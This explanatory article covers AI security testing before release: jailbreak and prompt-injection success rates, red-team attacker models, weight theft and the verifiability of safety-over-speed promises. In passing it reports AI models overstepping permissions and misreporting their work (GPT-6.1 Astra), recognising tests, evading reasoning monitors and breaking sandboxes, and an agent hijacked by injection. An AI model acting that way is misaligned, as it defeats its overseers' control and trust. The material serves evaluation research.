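# Security testing of AI models before release, and why promises to put safety before speed are hard to check

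## What security testing covers and what a promise of safety over speed claims

Security testing of an AI model examines what harm could follow if someone attacks the model, if someone uses it to attack others, or if the model itself acts beyond its permissions. Developers do much of this work before they release a model. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish part of their results. They also make safety-over-speed commitments, which are promises to delay or withhold a model if test results or other safety or security concerns require it, even at commercial cost.

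In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post of November 18, 2026, for example, OpenAI says that it is pacing the development and release of its models, and that it pauses training or holds back a model when it needs more time to meet its own standards. To judge such a statement, an outsider has to know what testers look for, where the company records the results, and exactly what it has claimed.

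### Four questions

Security testing covers whether outsiders can make the model misbehave, whether the model could help somebody carry out an attack, whether a thief can get hold of the model, and whether it stays within its permissions and its test environment. Each of these questions needs its own tests, and the results look quite different.

Outsiders have two main ways of making a model misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be the user, plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from the person it is working for. In red teaming, testers try both kinds of attack, using people or other models as the attackers. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of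 attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October update of two models, has separate chapters on jailbreaks, on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and on prompt injection. An attack success rate depends on the set of attacks used, so better attackers will raise it even if the model stays the same.

Security testers want to know whether a model is able to help an attacker, so they often remove its safeguards first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.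 The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50; the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI tested versions without the public versions' safeguards, so the result shows what those safeguards have to block, not what an ordinary customer can get out of the model. AISI described the result as a minimum because it suspected that the models could do more than it had seen.

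A result of twelve out of twelve doesn't show whether a model is too dangerous until someone has set a limit. A capability threshold sets that limit. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the research organisation METR for an imaginary developer, puts one such threshold at the point where a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not claim that its template would reduce the risks to an acceptable level. But two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold in this form.

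Testing for theft concerns the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. The tests mostly examine the company, including who can reach the files, whether encryption protects them, and what a dishonest employee could do. The result is closer to a grade than a percentage. Under METR's template, the developer must reach a level that RAND, an American research institute, calls SL3, at which most malicious attackers would fail to steal the weights. The developer must reach this level before it develops a model that crosses the cyber threshold, so it has to act on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

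A thief can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who does this without permission may copy the abilities but not the safeguards. The most useful output to train on is the model's reasoning before it answers, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover this reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the comparison does not separate their effects, and OpenAI chose the attackers.

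Permissions became a pressing matter once developers began to build agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that test whether an agent gets round an explicit denial, attacks systems outside its assignment, destroys or exposes data, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. (Alignment here means the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend.) *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog commentary by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead on a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI also tests the environment itself by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside it, escape its security boundaries, or contact agents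 that should be out of reach. One escape proves that the environment has a hole, but a month without one is much weaker evidence that it is secure.

An agent may notice that its conduct is being tested. OpenAI reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one would expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores had some value for ranking models. But a score could overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

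### How it relates to safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is any structured test of whether a model could cause harm through misuse, accident or its own behaviour. Security testing overlaps with it, and companies publish the two together. OpenAI's October document has chapters on jailbreaks and prompt injection, as well as on health advice, hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) and answers for users under 18. A model can give bad medical advice without being attacked. Both kinds of test need a set of tasks, a definition of harm and a scoring method, and both inform the same release decision.

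Safety testing and security testing differ in what the tester assumes about the source of the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with an example from communications engineering. To detect errors caused by a noisy line, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. This catches accidental changes, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

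Safety and security testing also use different statistics. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so a tester with enough data can estimate how often they happen. Attackers, however, adapt and go for the weakest point. A failure that happens once in a million ordinary uses may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. So a safety evaluator can reasonably report an average over typical use, while a security tester has to look for the worst case. The same safeguard may do well by one measure and badly by the other. Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training methods reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks bypass them easily.

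The line between AI safety and security is disputed. Some researchers count security problems as part of AI safety, some security specialists count safety as part of security, and Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 puts malicious use under safety. Misuse is especially hard to classify. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack and the model simply gives it, the presence of an adversary suggests a security problem. But nobody has attacked the model, and the victim is a third party. That suggests a safety problem on the older division of labour, in which safety protects the world from the system and security protects the system from the world.

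Critics say that jailbreaks do no real harm because the bomb-making instructions that jailbroken models produce are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is worth defending for its own sake, and that the practice will be useful when models can produce more dangerous information. Both sides have a point, and a release decision should consider both how often the guardrail fails and what the model can produce when it does.

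Agents that exceed their permissions make it even harder to separate safety from security. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety, since no malicious outsider is involved. But when OpenAI has its own models attack the controls that contain them, it treats the model as the opponent and looks for the weakest point, as security testers do. Judged by method, all four questions belong to security testing, but the one about permissions is excluded if security testing requires a malicious outsider.

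Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include security, and lawmakers who read the phrase narrowly and leave security out. A company's promise to put "safety" first can be misread in the same way. It may or may not cover delaying a release to protect the model's weights from theft, and unless the company says which, outsiders can't hold it to either reading.

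### "Before release" is now several moments

OpenAI now describes three stages for a model, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next, although the phrase "tested before release" suggests a single check. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and it says frontier training should have no live internet access. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes the model available more broadly to people and organisations.

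Early on, OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, so it relies on the sandbox and on monitoring. Later the model has access to more, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, reports that employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

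A model can do damage before any customer uses it, as happened in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal use also tests a model, sometimes better than the official tests do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company had given to a limited number of staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. The pause was a good response, but if anyone had asked earlier whether the model had been tested, the company would presumably have cited the inadequate evaluations in good faith.

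Companies vary a lot in how firmly they tie their tests to particular moments. METR's template sets lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods), after each phase of later training, before new teams get access and before the model gets new tools, then a full assessment before the model goes on the market. OpenAI uses softer wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". An outsider with access to the records could catch a company skipping a test on METR's list, but it is hard to see how a company could break an undertaking worded like OpenAI's.

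A model also keeps changing while people test it. Developers save versions called checkpoints during training, and the checkpoint that testers examined may differ from the one that customers get. If a model is tested in March and released in May, the test results may describe a similar but not identical version.

### The documents

Most of what outsiders know about all this comes from three kinds of document, and the company is the author of each.

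A safety framework is a developer's published rules on what it tests, which thresholds count and what happens when a model crosses one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short. It also noted that developers may update their policies over time. OpenAI's main framework is the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August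 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated November 17, 2026, has chapters on training data, internal deployment, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards. OpenAI also prepares internal reports, which its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* divides into Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports, on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reads both before making its recommendation. The public card is the company's account of its findings and is separate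 from the internal file it used to make its decision.

The safety case is the newest of these documents in AI and the most demanding. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. A system card can list test results and leave readers to interpret them, but a developer writing a safety case has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, which gives critics a specific argument to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

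OpenAI has moved towards this, though how far is unclear. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover only that training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. Seven weeks later OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true if the documents exist and fall short of the ideal, but readers can't confirm that without seeing one.

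### Four claims inside one promise

A company that says it put safety before speed has made four claims at once, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. It tested the right things.
2. It reported the results truthfully.
3. It let a rule that it had fixed in advance decide the outcome.
4. It accepted a delay that it would otherwise have avoided.

The choice of tests is the easiest of these to examine, because frameworks and system cards show what the company says it looked for. A critic can compare a card's table of contents with the four questions of security testing and see what is missing. The comparison won't reveal failures that nobody thought of, like those that OpenAI's staff ran into with the long-running model.

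Truthful reporting is harder to check from outside, though a company gives some evidence of it by publishing unflattering results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes several from the GPT-6.2 card. Resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, so OpenAI had to adjust what the models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A company that wanted only to look good would have left these results out. But the published list may still be incomplete, and only someone with access to the underlying records could tell.

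A rule fixed in advance is useful because it takes the decision away from people under pressure to ship. To do that, it must be precise enough to settle the decision and stable enough that it isn't changed when the result is unwelcome. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" in the *Preparedness Framework* leaves much to judgement, and the same leaders who feel the commercial pressure may reject the advisory group's recommendation. They may still decide well, but an outsider who sees a release or a delay will often be unable to tell whether the rule produced it or the company would have done the same without one.

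With the delay the trouble is of another kind, and better access only goes part of the way. Write R for the date on which the company releases a model, and R₀ for the date on which the same company would have released the same model if it had given safety no priority over speed. The delay that the promise is about is

D = R − R₀.

Anyone can look up R, but even the company can't look up R₀, because it belongs to a course of events that never happened. The closest substitute is the company's internal schedule, but schedules also slip for reasons other than safety. Suppose a company planned to release a model on October 1, released it on December 1, and attributes the two-month delay to safety. If the model would have needed six more weeks of training anyway to be worth selling, and the safety work went on during those weeks, safety accounts for only the rest of the delay, a little under three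 weeks.

Pauses in training, which comes before release testing, raise the same difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", in part through a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. A two-week pause delays a release by two weeks only if nothing else was holding it up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI claims that its later suspension of training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both claims are plausible, but they come from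 OpenAI, whose promise is in question, and neither includes the dates needed to calculate a delay.

A company can also keep its promise without any visible delay. It might build three months of testing into every schedule from the start, then release each model on the planned day. Someone who looked only for delays would wrongly conclude that the company had given up no time for safety.

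## Testing resistance to attack: prompt injection in the GPT-5.6 and Claude reports

The first two claims in a promise to put safety before speed are that the company tested the right things and that it reported the results truthfully. These claims are easiest to examine on a single kind of test. Prompt injection suits this purpose because several developers' models have published scores and outsiders run their own tests. It is also a practical danger. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that showed how an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything.

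The success rates that testers published for 2026 models run from zero to 94.3%. Part of that range reflects real differences between models, but a tester can also change a result greatly by redesigning only the test.

### Five choices behind one percentage

Designers of a prompt-injection test first define the attacker's goal. It has to be something that either happens or doesn't, such as the agent sending a private file to a stranger, because "the model misbehaves" is too vague to score. Looser goals need a judge, often another model, and judges make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company revised the grading in one of its tests, partly to make it harder for the attacking model to win by fooling the grader.

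Test results can also depend on the surface, the place where the model meets the attack, such as a chat window, a browser, a coding tool, a connector (a link to an app such as a mailbox) or a graphical desktop that the model operates itself. A model that does well on one surface may not do well on another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, it did worse than two larger Claude models, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

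Testers can use a fixed set of known attacks, or have a person or another model attack. A fixed set gives every model the same test, so it is good for comparing versions. But developers learn from the attacks in it, and after a while every new model passes. People and attacking models can change their approach when an attack fails.

An attack success rate depends on both the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. If the 30 successes fall in 30 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 30%. If they all fall in the same three scenarios, it is 3%. All of these figures are accurate, so a company could publish whichever one looks best. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI scores jailbreaks by the worst case and its newest prompt-injection test by the average.

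### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published the card on July 9, 2026, for three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The original version relied on known attacks. On attacks through connectors, robustness rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5, where 1 is a perfect score. Sol and Terra also scored 1.000, and Luna scored 0.999. Scores this high no longer distinguish one good model from another. OpenAI also ran stronger attacks through search and function calling (the commands a model sends to other software). Terra scored 0.946 on these, Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897. The table has no GPT-5.5 score for these stronger attacks, so readers can't compare the new models with their immediate predecessor.

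Twenty-five days after publishing the card, on August 3, OpenAI added results from a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, a model that it built to attack other models and does not release. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red was trained with a reward for each valid failure it caused, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their original task, so each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI specified what GPT-Red could control in each training environment, such as the body of an e-mail or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. In the August test, GPT-Red controlled a single message.

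The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defending model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol, in which a user tries to override instructions that should take priority. For indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, the average rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. An attack on Sol was therefore about 75 times as likely to work through a tool. TechRepublic cautions that the figures don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

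GPT-Red's 3.77% success rate is stronger evidence of resistance than the same rate from an old list of attacks would be, because GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a replica of an existing prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so the model was trained and tested against the same attacker. OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's success rates in environments it held out of training. This reduces the risk that a low rate only reflects familiarity with particular scenarios, but it does less to rule out familiarity with GPT-Red's methods.

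An average success rate can also be low even when one kind of attack works much better than the rest. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports their success rate against Sol only as "below 10%", which could mean 9% or 0.1%. If it is 9%, an attacker who knows about this class will use only those attacks and will succeed far more often than the 0.05% average.

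Other tests rank the three models in a different order. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it published a comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark that included all three. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes that comparison. The table below gives attack success rates, with OpenAI's robustness scores for known attacks converted to failure rates.

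| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Terra does best in the first row, Luna in the second and Sol in the third, so no single row is enough to determine which model is the most robust. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, chose to publish the third comparison, but Gray Swan designed the benchmark, and the gap between Sol and Luna is too large to dismiss.

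Cross reports that OpenAI gave the next generation, GPT-6 Sol, robustness scores of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score means a failure rate of 2.87%, a modest improvement on the earlier 3.77% if OpenAI kept the test the same. If GPT-Red or the scenarios changed in between, comparing the two rates reveals little about progress.

### Ten attempts, or a hundred

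An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Sol's indirect rate, p is 0.0377, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9623^10, or about 0.68. The attacker therefore has about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in 100. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 18 attempts at this rate and nearly 1,400 at the direct rate of 0.05%.

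Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and real attacks don't work like that. If 5% of scenarios are badly defended, with each attempt succeeding 75.4% of the time, and the other 95% are impossible to break, the average success rate per attempt is again 3.77%. But after ten attempts the attacker has broken into about 5% of the scenarios, and after 100 attempts it is still 5%, because persistence doesn't help against the rest. The formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts whenever the odds vary between scenarios but stay fixed within each one.

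Published results show this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan's benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rates for one and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface that ran to 200 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Observed with more attempts | Expected if independent |
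|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% at 200 |

The formula is close for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but far off at 100, because by then the attacker has already succeeded in the easy scenarios and is mostly retrying the harder ones. Attacks still succeeded in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts, which isn't reassuring.

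Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan runs public contests, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists one from November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The success rate per attempt was 2.8%. If everyone had those odds, a person who made 100 attempts would have only about a 6% chance of failing every time. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. Many probably gave up early, but skill must account for some of the difference, and a company has to worry about the skilled attackers.

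The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who studies each failure may have better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The attacker may also practise elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used them on the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The machine's owner would have seen few warning signs, because the failed attempts happened in the simulation. A limit on attempts therefore protects a system only if attackers can't build a good copy of it.

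### Anthropic's figures, and those for Google and Meta

Anthropic breaks its results down further than OpenAI does. According to VentureBeat, its 212-page system card of February 2026 gave attack success rates by surface, by number of attempts, and by whether safeguards were on. These are protections that a developer adds around the model to detect and block attacks. In the graphical-interface test, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

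In the browser, safeguards made a far bigger difference. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Customers use the version with safeguards.

The 0.5% figure is for Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before acting. With reasoning off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

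Opus 5 came next, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. A test can produce this result even if the true success rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 129 clean scenarios, the upper bound on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 2.3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean trials.

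Even that bound assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what the model will meet, but an attacker will look for the scenario that the testers forgot. So the headline's "solved" goes too far, though the improvement on earlier Claude models looks real. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, the rate at which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts also fell, from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who runs Schneier on Security, similarly thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

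Anthropic's later releases mostly continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection evaluation. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a separate section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

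Gray Swan's benchmark puts Google's and Meta's models on the same scale. In the July comparison, Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Google's models led in Gray Swan's later tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, came last at 94.3%. Gray Swan's changelog refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the July figures may come from an earlier edition and may not be directly comparable with the tracker's.

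Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called OpenAI's card "a light read" in the commentary *GPT-5.6* and complained that the card lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain. The complaint is largely fair on prompt injection. OpenAI's August addition averages results over surfaces and attempts, so a customer can't find out about browsers in particular or about the twentieth attempt. To its credit, OpenAI described its attacker in some detail and published the vending-machine episode, in which a live product failed.

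### Tests that the developers did not run alone

A company that designs, runs and scores its own attack tests can easily be lenient with itself. Outside contests make this harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, analysed a large public contest with Gray Swan, the UK's AISI and several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how Gray Swan invited people to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, in scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts.

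The attackers broke every model at least once, but that is a weak result by itself. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000, and by the rule of three, even a model that failed only once in 6,000 attempts would almost certainly have been broken. The differences between models are more informative. CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and did not consistently follow capability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

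The researchers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on a weaker one, but the reverse did not hold. A strong model will therefore look safer than it is if it is tested with a fixed set of attacks taken from contests against weak models.

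Several developers took part in the contest's analysis, so it was not fully independent of the companies whose models were attacked. People who compete in public may also behave differently from criminals, who keep a good attack to themselves.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI studied a related problem, the cost of breaking a model's defences with jailbreaks, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on July 29, 2026. The testers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. They looked for a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The score is the estimated cost of finding such an attack with FAR.AI's software.

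xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. As with the clean browser test, the lack of a successful attack gives only a bound, in this case a lower one, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million.

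FAR.AI acknowledges that its prices assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models an expert's skill increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The testers also held some attacks back. An expert might therefore need far less than $14,000, and a well-funded attacker could easily afford that much. Still, the comparison puts rival models through the same attacks, which a developer's own card can't do well. It also tested whole sets of safeguards, including filters and monitors, whereas OpenAI ran the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.6 card on the model without its full production protections, so the two results for Sol measure different things.

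### What a reader can check in a card

A reader without inside access can check which surfaces a company tested, whether it used known attacks or an adaptive attacker, whether a percentage counts attempts or scenarios, and whether the safeguards were on. If the card gives the number of trials, the reader can also calculate how high the true attack success rate could be despite a clean result. The prompt-injection section of the GPT-5.6 card reports scores of 1.000 for two models on connectors but omits the number of attacks, so outsiders can't make that calculation. The section also doesn't give an attack success rate that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the models.

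Omitted tests are much harder to detect, although comparing two cards sometimes reveals a gap. Three days after adding the GPT-Red results, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has only one row on prompt injection, the old connector test, on which the new Sol scores 1.000. It gives no GPT-Red rates and no scores for search and function calling. OpenAI states that the new Luna performs as well as earlier models, but the table has no column for Luna. This doesn't prove that the results were bad, since OpenAI may have considered the other tests less relevant to everyday chat or may not have rerun them.

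The same update shows why it matters which checkpoint was tested. After August 6, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use. ChatGPT had the August version, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had the July version. The 3.77% comes from the model that OpenAI tested before the August release, so a user of ordinary ChatGPT who looked up "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have found a number for a different set of weights. One of the cyber tests of Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's cards also used a pre-release version. Developers could state for each result which checkpoint produced it and what changed afterwards.

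Even when the right checkpoint is tested, safeguards can make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in Fable. A result for the model without safeguards applies to both, but a result with Fable's safeguards is little evidence of how Mythos would perform in those fields. Anthropic handled this well in an earlier post about its browser extension. A chart there showed results for each model alone, with the old safeguards, and with the improved ones, so readers could see how much of the progress came from the models and how much from the safeguards.

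Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, sometimes write that they may be under evaluation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 models did this more often than other recent Claude models.

Finally, developers keep making fixes after the tests. OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. A published weakness may therefore no longer exist, and a fix may have introduced a new one. These fixes also make it harder to compare models over time. The scores for older models in the GPT-5.6 card come from recent versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that they may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. A reader who wants to know how robust GPT-5.5 was at release has to check the GPT-5.5 card, which may report a different test.

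## From test result to release decision: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest level of cyber capability in its own rules. Less than four weeks later, still in September, it withheld the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work.

### Levels, evidence and decision-makers

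The rules date back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In the second version, of April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each kind of capability has two levels. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

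1. Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access to it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one.

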